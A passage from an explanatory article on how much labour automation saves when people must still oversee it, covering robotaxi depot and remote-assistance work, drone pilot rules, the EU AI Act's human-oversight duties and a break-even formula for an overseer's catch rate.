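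Other work has moved to depots. A human taxi driver may clean the car, refuel it and notice a strange noise from the brakes. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, security staff and people who prepare the cars for passengers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) also reports that robotaxi services redistribute work across different roles. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needed half an hour a day of cleaning and charging that a driver would otherwise do, that would come to 10,500 hours a week, nearly as much as all the remote assistance.

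Waymo says it brings hundreds of jobs to each city it serves. Many of these aren't extra jobs, since taxis with drivers need mechanics too. Engineers also have to develop the software and prepare the cars for new cities, and so far that work is spread over few cars. Salvador cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. As fleets grow, the engineering work per car should fall. The cleaning work per car won't fall in the same way, because each added car needs cleaning too.

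The remaining jobs can also demand different skills. A taxi driver follows the street as it changes, while a remote agent sees it for a few seconds and then moves on to another car, perhaps in another city. She avoids the boredom of watching a quiet screen, but she has to judge each scene without having seen what led up to it.

### When the law requires a person

Some laws limit the saving however well the machine works. In 2021 US rules generally required a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, so a company needed one pilot for every drone in the air and saved almost no labour, even when the drone did nearly all the flying. Colin Guinn, a former head of the drone maker DJI's North American business, told Tech Brew that the pilot was "the biggest expense", and that on about 90% of commercial flights the pilot just loaded a flight plan, pressed a button and watched.

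Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include systems that sort job applications or assess whether somebody should get credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

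These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. Most driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules, and an ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

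The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For most high-risk uses, oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person on the loop may be enough. An employer could perhaps let software sort applications while a recruiter watches the results and reverses some of them. How much labour this saves depends on how closely regulators expect her to monitor them.

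Some people think humans should stay involved regardless of how well the machines perform. Katz said that "you can never eliminate the human from the loop", and Tech Brew expected one operator to look after many machines, but thought an operator would always be needed. Jeff Linnell, whose company sold software for managing robots, said that if a robot unloads trucks with 95% accuracy, a person could bring this to 100%. He thought a good arrangement would keep 100 robots working, which would still save a great deal of labour. Reaching 100% accuracy would require the person to notice every remaining mistake, which the evidence on monitoring makes doubtful.

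American policy debate focuses more on the helpers themselves. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal rules for them, and his office's findings suggest these might cover matters such as licences and response times. Cummings also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. Staffing rules would directly reduce the saving, because companies would have to pay for helpers who are idle on most days, though the expense may be justified if it keeps ambulances moving on the other days.

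Conversely, a company could satisfy such laws with a person who contributes very little. A recruiter who has to confirm 100 rejections an hour, for example, has 36 seconds for each and will probably agree with nearly all of them. The employer still pays her wages, but the applicants gain almost nothing from her review.

The break-even rule gives a rough test of whether an overseer is worth keeping. On average, she prevents a loss of e × c × L per case, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of errors she catches and L is the loss from each error. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, each error costs $2,000 and she catches half of them, she prevents $20 of losses per case. If she costs $5 per case, she is well worth keeping. If she catches only 10% of errors, she prevents $4 per case, which is less than she costs. A law that requires her presence treats both situations alike, so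 a regulator would have to ask for her catch rate to tell them apart.
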